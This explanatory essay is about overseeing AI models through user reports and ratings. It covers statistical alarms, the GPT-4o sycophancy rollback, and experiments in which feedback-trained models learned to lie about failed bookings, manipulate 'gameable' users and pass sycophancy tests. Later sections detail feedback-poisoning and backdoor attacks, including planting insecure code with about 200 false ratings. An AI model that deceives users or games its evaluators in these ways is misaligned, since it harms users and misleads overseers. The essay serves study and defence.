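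The researchers tried the method on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid vaccination. They fed in the reports in the order they arrived, divided into 29 groups by age and sex. With β = 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Studies confirmed only later that young men were the worst-affected group. But the researchers knew which illness to look for, and a real overseer in early 2021 might not have. They also had to estimate the size of each group, which they did by multiplying its age share by its sex share.

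The second case used simulated reports from 183,000 people whom three large American lenders had refused mortgages in 2019. Harm meant being refused despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. With β = 1.2, and applicants more likely to complain the healthier their finances, the test raised its first alarm after 638 reports on average. When complaints were misdirected, with the applicants in the worst finances complaining most, it took only 403. The alarm was then slightly less accurate, but the groups it flagged were still at higher risk, at 1.65 times the average compared with 1.70 in the first scenario.

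### What carries over to AI

An AI company's most useful advantage over a drug regulator is that it controls who gets which version. In an A/B test that gives an update to 10% of users, the company knows exactly what share of users have it, and those users should report problems about as readily as the rest, so *b* is close to 1. That assumption is weaker if people can see that they have the new version, or if the press names it.

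Frequent releases, however, make a new problem harder to detect. The vaccines in the myocarditis study stayed the same for months, while Cursor can release several versions of its coding model in a day. If the invented company replaced its model daily, its 40 file reports a week would give it about six per version, far fewer than the 80 the test needs. It could instead pool every version that shares a change, such as the new clean-up code, and compare them with the versions that lack it.

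Each report also has to be matched to the right version and server. Few users know which version they had, and the faults in Claude in 2025 depended partly on which servers handled a request, so the software would have to record both. The simplest form of the test also assumes that each report is an independent draw from a stable mix. A viral thread can break that assumption by bringing in reports from 200 similar people in an afternoon. Dai, Gradu and colleagues say that the mathematics can handle less regular data, but an overseer would still have to notice the thread.

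A regulator or charity usually doesn't know what share of users has each version, so it can't run this test without the company's help. But it can calculate the proportional reporting ratio if it receives reports about several companies' systems and sorts them all the same way.

### Low alarms and high alarms

The European Medicines Agency found no accepted standard for where to set the threshold, only a trade-off between false signals and missed ones. In the invented company's case, it looks like this for the fault that touches 20,000 new people every week and adds only 10 reports:

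| Alarm rings at | False alarms | Average wait to catch the fault | People affected by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 reports (2 standard deviations) | About three every two years | 3 weeks | 56,000 |
| 59 reports (3 standard deviations) | One every six or seven years | 9 weeks | 170,000 |
| 66 reports (4 standard deviations) | Less than one a century | 58 weeks | 1.2 million |

False alarms mostly take up the time of the company's engineers, while users have to put up with a real fault until it is caught. Since the company also chooses the threshold, it has a reason to set it too high. With these numbers, two standard deviations looks clearly better, because it stops the fault six weeks sooner and adds only one investigation every eight months. The choice is harder with 200 categories, because the low threshold would produce several false alarms a week and the staff might start to ignore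 them.

False alarms also hurt users if the overseer responds in public. MacKrill and colleagues cite studies in which news coverage of the side effects of statins led patients to stop taking these cholesterol-lowering drugs and, in Denmark, led to more heart attacks. Checking session records privately doesn't carry this risk, so the overseer can do it after far fewer reports than a public warning would require.

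Choosing β involves the same tradeoff. In the mortgage simulation, raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 increased the average wait from 638 reports to more than 16,000, but the flagged group's risk was only somewhat higher, at 1.98 times the average instead of 1.70. Dai, Gradu and colleagues advise starting with a low β and raising it if alarms come quickly, which their method allows without invalidating the test.

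A high threshold delays detection most for small groups. In the betting example, a version with 10% of users and 30% of reports took about 80 reports to flag. A version with 1% of users and 3% of reports is over-represented to the same degree, but flagging it takes about 1,000. People who use an assistant in a less common language, or on an old computer, could therefore be just as badly affected as a larger group and wait more than ten times as long for anyone to notice.

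## Honest feedback that misleads

A statistical alarm can go off only if people complain, and people rarely complain about an answer they like. Suppose the invented company's assistant finishes a clean-up and either announces that everything is in order or admits that it left half the files alone because it couldn't tell which were temporary. The first message will probably get more thumbs-up, even in the session where the assistant deleted the folder, because the programmer rates the message before looking for the folder.

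A rating records what one person thought of an answer when they clicked. If a chatbot assures a man that he was right to stop speaking to his brother, he may sincerely click thumbs-up, but he might need months to find out whether the advice was good. The brother can't rate the answer and may not know that a chatbot was involved.

The users who rate answers are also a small minority and may not be typical. Suppose 60% of users enjoy a flattering answer and 40% find it irritating. If 1% of the pleased users and 0.5% of the irritated users rate it, 75% of the ratings will be thumbs-up. If those rates are reversed, 43% will be. The company sees only the ratings, so it can't tell which case it is in.

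### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user between conversations) and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the model's primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

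For example, suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. These numbers are invented because OpenAI did not publish how it weighted the signals.

| Weight on user approval | Candid answer's total | Flattering answer's total |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 15% | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.69 |

If one change moves 15% of the weight to user approval, the candid answer still scores well above the flattering one. If a second change moves another 15%, the flattering answer scores slightly higher, and training starts to push the model towards it. A team that tested either change alone would not have seen the problem.

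Before the release, the update's formal tests generally looked good, and so did its A/B test. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that four employees recalled one candidate, known internally as HH, standing out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return the next day. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not yet made that work part of the release process.

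Staff who tried the model by hand were less happy with it. According to OpenAI, some testers thought it felt slightly off, some worried about its tone and style, and nobody had specifically asked them to look for sycophancy. The Decoder, summarising the New York Times investigation, reports a clearer warning: the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too sycophantic. The difference matters because managers can overrule vague unease more easily than a named fault. In both accounts, the company gave priority to the favourable numbers from users.

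OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering users, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Staff watched usage and user feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as they intended. Late that night they changed its standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

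Users' approval helped cause the fault and their complaints helped expose it, but they didn't necessarily change their minds. If 95% of users found the new model slightly nicer and 5% found it alarming, it would win an A/B test on average ratings, and after a full release the 5% would still be enough people to fill social media with complaints. The complaints also described what the model was doing, which the ratings couldn't. An A/B test can show that users prefer one version, but not that they prefer it because it agrees with them.

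The Decoder notes that the March version OpenAI restored in the rollback had sycophancy problems too, although OpenAI called it more balanced. Users complained only about flattery that was bad enough to notice. If OpenAI had taken a fall in complaints as proof that the problem was fixed, it would have left in place the flattery that users didn't notice.

### Models that learn to win ratings

OpenAI stopped the process after one update. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, let it run on, using simulated users so that nobody got hurt. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model whose developer had already given it safety training, and repeated four steps:

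1. The model replies to thousands of simulated users.
2. A second language model plays each user and scores the reply from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. Preference training on both groups produces the next version of the model.

Training stopped when the scores no longer rose. The training method, KTO, suits thumbs data because it needs only answers marked good or bad, whereas older methods need people to compare two answers to the same question.

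The researchers built four settings. In the first, users with a problem such as gambling or drinking talked to a therapist-like chatbot and gave it high scores if it encouraged the habit. In the second, users asked for a restaurant table or a flight, but the booking tool always failed and they couldn't see the error. In the third, users asked whether to do something risky, such as skipping medication. In the fourth, they asked leading political questions.

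The original model behaved well in nearly all of these conversations. Within a few rounds of training, it began to encourage drug use, agree with extreme political views, and play down the dangers of whatever the user was considering. When a booking failed, it told users that their table was booked, since admitting the error had earned low scores. Users who don't know about a failure like this have no reason to report it.

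Real users would not all reward such behaviour, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Most users now scored sound advice highly, but a minority, whom the paper calls "gameable", rewarded encouragement. Each user had a stored profile, like ChatGPT's memory, and the gameable users' profiles described them as easily convinced by the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to identify them and behave badly only with them. In one pair of test cases, a restaurant owner called Mateo asked for help with his temper, and the model encouraged him to explore the causes of his anger. When the researchers changed only his character traits, so that he thought the chatbot infallible, it advised him to shout at his staff and family more often.

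This happens because the model can tell users apart. Encouraging everybody's bad habits would please 2% of users and annoy the other 98%, so training would discourage it, but the model can encourage only the 2% without annoying anyone else. As with the deleted folders, a company's averages would hardly show the harm. If the gameable users' scores rose from 3 to 9 and nobody else's changed, the overall average would rise by 0.12 points, which the company would record as a small improvement.

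The model might have relied mostly on profiles that stated a user's gullibility, so the researchers ran further versions with half the users gameable. In one, the only clue was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. In others, the opening messages contained little or no sign of who was gameable, so the model had to judge from the user's next reply. It was less accurate, but it still behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users, compared with 20% of conversations with the others.

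#### Safeguards that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to train on user ratings without producing harmful behaviour. The first, mixing ordinary safety training into every round, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data. But it did improve the model's results on public tests. On one test of sycophancy, where higher is worse, the score fell from 0.14 before any training to 0.06. A developer who relied on that test would have thought the trained model was safer than the original.

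The other safeguard used a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before they could serve as good examples. The researchers tried four versions, including one that graded harm from 1 to 5 and one that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk people out of booking instead. When one user wanted a film festival pass but worried about reading subtitles, the filtered model agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a trailer first, without admitting that the booking tool had failed. This is harder to catch because a sensible friend might give the same advice.

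The filter removes only the conversations it recognises as harmful, so the model trains on the harmful behaviour that gets past it. In therapy conversations, the filter correctly removed much of the bad material, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline cases that remained.

General tests didn't detect the damage. With 2% of users gameable, the model scored 0.13 on the same sycophancy test, against 0.14 before training, because the test contained none of the cues that set off the bad behaviour. Language models asked to judge the therapy and political conversations recognised the harm, but often missed it in the subtler booking and advice settings. These judges also needed to see conversations like those the model had trained on, which normally only the developer has.

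Williams and colleagues simulated their users, and they admit that parts of their settings are unrealistic. The booking tool fails every time, and people who skip their medication always feel wonderful afterwards. The model was small even for 2024, though the researchers also trained three sizes of Google's Gemma 2. Their main defence is the 2% result, which means that only a few real users have to rate the way the simulated ones did for the same problem to arise. They also point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging people to seriously harm themselves or others happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This suggests a link, but most companies don't disclose enough for a fair comparison.

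Paid raters are harder to exploit individually because the model usually knows nothing about them. The experiment suggests that a developer training on users' ratings could get part of that protection by first removing stored memories and profiles. The model would lose some personalisation, and it could still learn to exploit users through clues in the conversation. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

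### What real users approve of

Anthropic has a large collection of real ratings to compare with the simulations. *Who's in Charge?*, a paper by Anthropic researchers and outside colleagues, looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning they could lead people to false beliefs, to value judgements that weren't really theirs, or to actions they might regret. Severe cases were rare in a general sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorting somebody's beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand.

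Among more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those that a language model flagged for moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average, for all three kinds of risk. In some of them, Claude had confirmed a user's theory of persecution. In others, it had called the user's partner "toxic" or written out every message for the user to send.

Among conversations with signs that harm had already happened, ratings were still above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief and perhaps acted on it, but far below average when users had sent a message that Claude wrote and then regretted it. Ratings therefore do reflect harm if the user recognises it before leaving the conversation, but a user who has come to believe in a conspiracy does not yet see any harm.

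This evidence is observational. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Flagged conversations also became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June. Claude's behaviour may have changed. Another possibility is that better models make fewer obvious mistakes, so fewer people click thumbs-down about mistakes and personal conversations make up a larger share of the remaining feedback.

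Anthropic's researchers also tested a preference model, which predicts the answers people would prefer and supplies a reward signal in training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit answers that take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and checked whether picking the answers that the preference model scored highest produced more disempowering ones. It made little difference. The preference model was trained for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may be why it didn't favour disempowering answers as the raters did, though it didn't select against them either. The AI grader that classified the answers was noisy, so the test could have missed a small effect in either direction.

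#### Experiments on flattery

Controlled experiments can separate the effect of flattery from other differences between conversations. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments, with 2,405 participants in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their past for eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had set up either to take their side or not. Those whose chatbot agreed with them rated themselves 25% more in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

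In a preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), participants rated the quality of the agreeing chatbot's answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The agreeing chatbot also made people less willing to apologise, but it would have won an A/B test based on user ratings.

In that experiment nobody knew who had been in the wrong, so some participants may have been right to feel surer of themselves. The other two experiments address this by using invented situations based on Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be at fault. The effects were larger, with participants feeling 43% to 62% more in the right and 21% to 28% less willing to make amends. But these participants only imagined themselves in the quarrel, and none of the three experiments checked whether people later apologised.

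Cheng and colleagues also varied warmth separately from agreement. A friendly, humanlike reply had no more effect on people's judgements than a flat, mechanical one with the same content, and it made no difference whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. So making replies less gushing without reducing their agreement with the user would probably fix very little.

These are effects of a single conversation, but people also didn't tire of an agreeable chatbot over three weeks. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 people to a chatbot that agreed with them, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot discussed a personal matter with it every other day. People with the agreeable chatbot felt more understood as the weeks went on, even though it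 remembered nothing between conversations, and they consistently found it more helpful than the other groups found theirs.

Meanwhile they became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference is small, and the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory, so the finding needs repeating. Participants saw other people just as much as before. The finding matters for oversight mainly because users thought each session went well, so no rating of the chatbot would have revealed the effect.

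In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels and chose one to keep using. The agreeable chatbot got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it mostly said that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who picked the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. So users can often tell the difference, but many did not choose based on the quality of the advice.

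### When users campaign for a model

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed older models, including the flattering GPT-4o, from ChatGPT without warning. Complaints filled Reddit, including some from users who wanted GPT-4o back. Some people had lost a working routine, and for others the loss was personal. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. Three days after the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that GPT-4o would return.

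Altman conceded that it had been a mistake to withdraw models people relied on so suddenly. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) attributes the reversal to anger at the new model's colder manner. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI soon put GPT-4o back in the standard menu for all paying users and that Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

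Evidence that some users had come to harm appeared the same week. Platformer cites a Wall Street Journal analysis of 96,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. It found dozens in which the chatbot made delusional claims to users who seemed to believe them. Posted conversations are not a random sample, so the analysis doesn't show how common such cases are, nor does it show that GPT-4o was worse than other models. But a user who believed such claims would have little reason to complain about the chatbot, and might well join a campaign to save it.

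OpenAI kept GPT-4o for another six months. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model on 13 February, saying that it had built more warmth and more choice of personality into GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described a second revolt, again partly about the newer model's coldness. OpenAI didn't mention harm in its announcement, but people briefed on the decision gave another reason in a Wall Street Journal report that To Vima reprinted. They said officials had found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harmful outcomes.

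To Vima points out that 0.1% could mean hundreds of thousands of people, and that only customers paying at least $20 a month could use GPT-4o, which they had to pick from a submenu for every new chat. If one user in twenty paid, the share among people who could choose it would be 2%. That figure shows that most people had moved on, but it doesn't measure how much the rest depended on the model, and an overseer should worry most about the heaviest users.

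I think overseers should separate the claims in such a campaign and answer each one. Users are the best judges of whether a sudden withdrawal broke their work, and the remedy is more notice. Platformer recommended several months' notice, except where a model poses a catastrophic risk. OpenAI gave fifteen days' notice, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's promise, even though the model had already been available for six months since it was restored.

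When users ask for a warmer model, a company could make it friendlier without making it agree with them more, since Cheng and colleagues found that a friendly style did not by itself harm people's judgement. This may not satisfy everyone. When Ibrahim and colleagues gave all their chatbots the same instructions about tone, people still preferred the one that agreed with them.

The campaigners, however sincere, can't settle whether a model is good for its users. They know their own experience, and the overseer should take it seriously, since a model that helps somebody through depression is doing real good. But they can't speak for users whom the model harmed, or for relatives who never used it. Harm to some users also doesn't automatically justify taking the model from everybody. People may choose a flattering companion as they choose other comforts, and withdrawing it could hurt somebody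 who relies on it.

OpenAI could have gathered better evidence by retiring GPT-4o in stages. It could have moved a random half of willing users to the newer model a month before the rest, then compared how the two groups were sleeping, working and getting on with other people. That would have measured both the harm of keeping the model and the harm of removing it, which the volume of protest and the 0.1% usage figure do not.

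### Weighing ratings against other evidence

Ratings are still useful despite these problems. OpenAI still says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and the regretted messages in Anthropic's data support that. A thumbs-up is weaker evidence because it rules out only the faults the user could see. But a thumbs-down can also penalize an honest answer, as it did when the simulated assistant admitted that a booking had failed.

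How much weight a signal deserves depends on how much it differs between good and bad models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one update in ten makes a model too flattering, and that flattering updates win their A/B tests 90% of the time and sound ones 80%. An update that wins then has an 11% chance of making the model too flattering, barely above the original 10%, because most sound updates win too. Suppose also that expert testers feel uneasy about 60% of the flattering updates and 10% of the sound ones. If they are uneasy about an update that has won its A/B test, the chance rises to 43%.

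OpenAI faced roughly this situation in April 2025, when users favoured a model in A/B tests but testers felt something was off. It treated the two findings as a disagreement and sided with the users. It should have expected a flattering model to do well in A/B tests, so the favourable result did not address the testers' concern. Taking a few days to find out what felt off would have done little harm compared with releasing the model to everybody.

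Experts have blind spots too. OpenAI's testers worried about style and may not have identified the real fault, and a small team with shared tastes could reject a model that would benefit most people. Testers' unease is a reason to run another test, but it is a bad substitute for one if the company lets it decide every release.

The missing evidence is mostly about what happens later. For some tasks, a company can collect it automatically. The invented company could check a day after each clean-up whether the user had restored anything from a backup, and discount a thumbs-up if so. Cursor already measures whether its assistant's edits stay in users' code. Advice is harder, because somebody has to ask people how things turned out. To detect an effect as small as the one on social satisfaction, a company would need about 400 people in each group, which is easy for a product with millions of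 users. The three-week wait is the bigger problem, because Cursor can retrain its model every five hours and could go through more than 100 versions before the result appears.

After the rollback, OpenAI made several changes to its process. It undertook to:

- add tests for sycophancy to its release checks
- let problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unhealthy personality, block a launch as other safety problems do
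- block launches on the strength of indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even when A/B tests look good
- invite some users to try new models early and comment directly
- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations

The third of these deals directly with the April mistake, but outsiders can't easily check it because it is a promise about how managers will act under pressure. OpenAI did not promise to stop training on thumbs ratings. Its later trouble with goblins came from a different reward signal, but that signal also trained a model to do something nobody had meant to reward, and a year of the new process hadn't prevented it.

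In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That would help where people come to regret an answer, but it wouldn't have caught what Ibrahim and colleagues found, because people using the agreeable chatbot were still pleased with it after three weeks. To know whether its product is good for people, a company has to ask about something other than the product, such as whether a user made up with their brother.

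## Fake ratings that change what a model learns

The people who rated flattering answers highly in those experiments did so sincerely. An attacker might give a thumbs-up to an answer they know is false because they want the model to give it to everyone. Feedback poisoning means giving false ratings so that a model trained on them learns what the attacker wants.

An ordinary user seems badly placed to change what a model learns through fake ratings. They can write any prompt and rate the answer up or down, but they can't write the answer, and preference training only makes answers the model has already given more or less likely. If the invented company's assistant never writes insecure code, an attacker has no insecure code to reward. But a model will often write something bad if the prompt asks for it, and the attacker can then rate that answer as good. It is less obvious that this would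 change the model's answers to the ordinary questions other people ask.

### How one rating moves a model

The training method that Williams and colleagues used on their simulated users was KTO. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky's theory of how people weigh gains and losses. Like other training methods, it adjusts the model to make a number called the loss as small as possible. For one answer *y* to a prompt *x*, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down weighted equally:

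loss = 1 − σ( f × β × (r − z) )

- *f* is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down.
- *r* is log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ), where π(y|x) is the model's current probability of giving the answer and π₀(y|x) was its probability before training. If nothing has changed, *r* is 0.
- *z* is the average of *r* over all the answers the model might now give to this prompt, which measures how far it has drifted overall.
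- β sets how quickly the effect levels off, and is often 0.1.
- σ is an S-shaped curve, σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^−u), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

After a thumbs-up, the loss falls as *r* rises above *z*, so training makes the answer more likely. A thumbs-down does the reverse.

The strength of the push depends partly on the slope of the S-curve, which is steepest where *r* equals *z* and flattens on both sides. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that an answer has almost no further effect once *r* is far enough from *z* in either direction. They consider this partly an advantage, since an answer that is very hard for the model to learn may be mislabeled.

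That could protect a model from false ratings, but only late in training. When training starts, *r* and *z* are 0 for every answer, so a false rating pushes as hard as a true one. With β at 0.1 and *z* near 0, the push drops to about two-fifths of its maximum only when the answer has become roughly 500 million times more or less likely than it was before training. Long answers start with tiny probabilities, so such ratios are possible, but reaching them takes a lot of training.

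The push also depends on how often the model already gives the false answer. Suppose it gives one of two answers, and gives the false one with probability *p*. A thumbs-up on the false answer pushes the model in proportion to 1 − *p*, so it has almost no effect if the model already gives that answer nearly every time. The attacker can only reward the false answer when it appears, which happens with probability *p*, so the average push per attempt is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). That is 0.25 if the model is evenly split, and about 0.01 if it gives the false answer 1% or 99% of the time. An attempt therefore has about 25 times as much effect on an evenly split model as on a nearly certain one.

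### Two hundred false ratings

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025, since revised) studies an attacker who prompts a model to pick at random between a true answer and a false one. The attacker clicks thumbs-up when the false answer appears and thumbs-down when the true one does. OpenAI's GPT-5 followed such prompts and gave the false answer 43% of the time. Two open models with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) gave it 47% and 68% of the time.

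The researchers, most of them at MIT, then trained one of the small models, Zephyr, on 2,000 rated answers. A public dataset that stood in for honest users supplied 1,800 of them, and the other 200 were the attacker's. A script assembled the attacker's examples to look like records of such conversations, so the experiment only simulated an attack on a company.

The researchers tried to teach the model that an invented African animal called a wag exists, that certain false financial headlines are true (such as a 9% one-day fall in the S&P 500), and that code should skip the check that it has connected to the genuine server, which would let an eavesdropper intercept the data. They tested the model with two-option multiple-choice questions and with open questions, using GPT-4o to judge whether the open answers contained the false material.

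| What the false ratings taught | Training method | False option chosen | False material in free answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invented animal exists | KTO | 51% or 65%, from 5% before | Almost none |
| False financial news | KTO | 81%, from 34% before | Almost none |
| Insecure code | KTO | 53% | 60% |
| The invented animal exists | DPO | 11% | 5% |

The higher figure for the wag comes from a version in which the attacker's prompts also included an ordinary question about the animal. Guessing between the two options would score 50%, so in the weaker version the model went from correctly rejecting the wag to answering at about chance. In the stronger version, it treated the wag as real more often than not. The score for the financial news was already high before the attack, which the researchers think is because small models tend to make things up when asked vague questions about markets.

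The insecure code should worry the invented company most. It appeared in free-form answers, the kind programmers get from an assistant, and it would run normally, so few users would notice anything to report.

#### Where the attack was weak

The model almost never repeated the invented facts when the researchers asked an open question such as "What is a wag?" With datasets of up to 5,000 ratings, as many as 40% of them false, it went back to the answers it would have given before. In a preliminary run with 10,000 ratings, half of them false, it produced the false material 16% of the time, but an attacker could not realistically supply half of a company's ratings.

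Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is harder to overturn what a model knows than to encourage something it already does sometimes, such as writing careless code. Another of their experiments points to a further reason. They gave the model 200 examples in which the false claim was the answer to an ordinary question, which no user could arrange through the rating buttons. The model then chose the false option 97% of the time and repeated the claim in 93% of free answers. Preference training can therefore teach a false fact thoroughly, but what the model learns from an attacker's contrived prompt seems to carry over poorly to normal questions.

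The two kinds of test are also less comparable than they look in the table. For the free-answer tests, the researchers trained with a fifth of the usual step size and three passes through the data, because the model otherwise risked collapsing. The model that chose the false option in multiple choice was therefore not always the same model that did not state it in free answers.

DPO (direct preference optimization) learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, instead of separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Hillel and colleagues report 11% for the false option in multiple choice after DPO, but their wording leaves it unclear whether this is how often the model chose that option or how much that rate rose. Either way, it is far below the 51% for separate ratings, though they call the two methods' results comparable.

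*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) offers a possible explanation from another experiment, in which a tenth of the training pairs rewarded answers hostile to AI. After DPO, two models favoured the hostile answer in 98.7% and 99.6% of those pairs, up from 6.5% and 1.3%, but they gave hostile answers to new questions much less reliably. DPO rewards a model for widening the gap between the probabilities of the two answers, which it can do by making the rejected answer less likely even if the preferred answer remains unlikely.

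The researchers didn't test any commercial system. They say companies may have safeguards they couldn't evaluate, and they contacted major providers before publishing. Their model also trained only on the ratings, whereas OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of several signals. A signal that rewards correct answers would discourage a false headline, but it might not discourage insecure code, because the code still gives the right output.

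### Why the count can matter more than the share

In the financial-news experiment, the attack's success depended more on the number of false ratings than on their share of the total. With 100 false ratings among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false option 73% of the time. Collecting more honest ratings may therefore protect a company less than it expects. If only the share mattered, an attacker who needed 100 false ratings out of 10,000 would need 10,000 out of a million.

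Hillel and colleagues attribute this to the direction in which each rating pushes the model. The false ratings all push it towards the same claim. The clean ratings push it in thousands of other directions, nearly all of them irrelevant to that claim, so they don't cancel the false ones. For example, the model wouldn't learn anything about the stock market from ten thousand people rating recipes and cover letters.

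The best evidence for this pattern comes from a larger study of an earlier stage of training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on text that included a small number of documents planted to make them produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. This kind of hidden behaviour is known as a backdoor. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

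They found the same when they fine-tuned (trained further) an existing 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

In these experiments, almost nothing in the clean data concerned the trigger phrase, and few honest users would have rated an answer about wags. When honest users do rate a subject, their ratings can counteract the false ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when ratings of the same two answers conflict, a KTO update moves the model towards the answer that the majority prefers, if it gives thumbs-up and thumbs-down equal weight. I therefore think the useful figure is the attacker's share of the ratings on that subject. A hundred false ratings might not change what a model says about the moon landings, but might greatly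 change what it says about a small company that three people ask about each month.

Both studies leave the risk to a real product uncertain. The ratings experiment stopped at 10,000 clean examples, so extending its result to millions is a guess. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training weakened their backdoors, and they didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the full process of turning a raw model into a chatbot.

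#### What earlier attacks assumed

Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in March 2016, within a day of launching it on Twitter, after users got it to post racist abuse. Users produced many of the worst posts by telling Tay to repeat their words, so the case is weak evidence of what users can teach a model through ratings.

By 2023, researchers were poisoning the data that companies collect from users. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes planted examples that made a model err whenever it saw a chosen phrase, such as a film character's name. Attacks on preference data followed, but most assumed an attacker with more control than a user who can only rate answers thumbs up or thumbs down. According to *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), Rando and Tramèr were the first to corrupt a reward model, which learns from human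 preferences to score answers, though the amount of poisoned data they needed may be impractical.

Later attacks needed fewer false ratings. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes RankPoison, a 2024 attack in which a dishonest annotator flips the labels on selected comparisons to make the model write unusually long answers after a trigger word. *SAFER* (2025) cites work from the same year in which falsifying 0.5% of preferences planted a backdoor through DPO. It also cites an attack that got past conventional defences by flipping only 0.3% of labels.

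Most of these results are reported as the share of the data that was poisoned, and Souly and colleagues point out that the earlier studies didn't vary the mixture of clean and poisoned data. If a dataset stays the same size, the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data rise together, so nobody can tell which one caused the effect.

### Filtering the ratings

A company can try to remove false ratings before it trains on them. The attack on Zephyr is easy to spot because the attacker's prompt already contains the text of the false answer. The company could skip ratings of answers that mostly repeat what the user supplied. It would lose some honest ratings from people who asked for a translation or an edit, but it should be able to do without those. The insecure code would be harder to catch this way. The attacker only needs to mention a setting and let the model write the rest,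 and honest programmers ask for the same setting when they work on a test server.

The timing and source of ratings can also reveal an attack. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends recording how fast each source sends ratings and comparing their distribution with a baseline, to catch, for example, a fivefold jump in top ratings for one tool from a single region or range of internet addresses. This recommendation is untested. It should expose a lone user who sends 200 ratings about one animal in an afternoon, but a patient user could avoid detection by spreading them over months.

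Other filters score a rating by its likely effect on the model. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) estimates how much each rating helps or harms a model's agreement with a small set of expert-labelled examples. In simulations, this picked out ratings from a less skilled labeller that conflicted with the expert's judgement. The method was shown to find careless or biased labelling, but it depends on what the experts labelled. If they labelled nothing about wags, a false rating about wags would probably look harmless. One existing way of calculating such scores needs up to 16 terabytes of storage for 100,000 examples.

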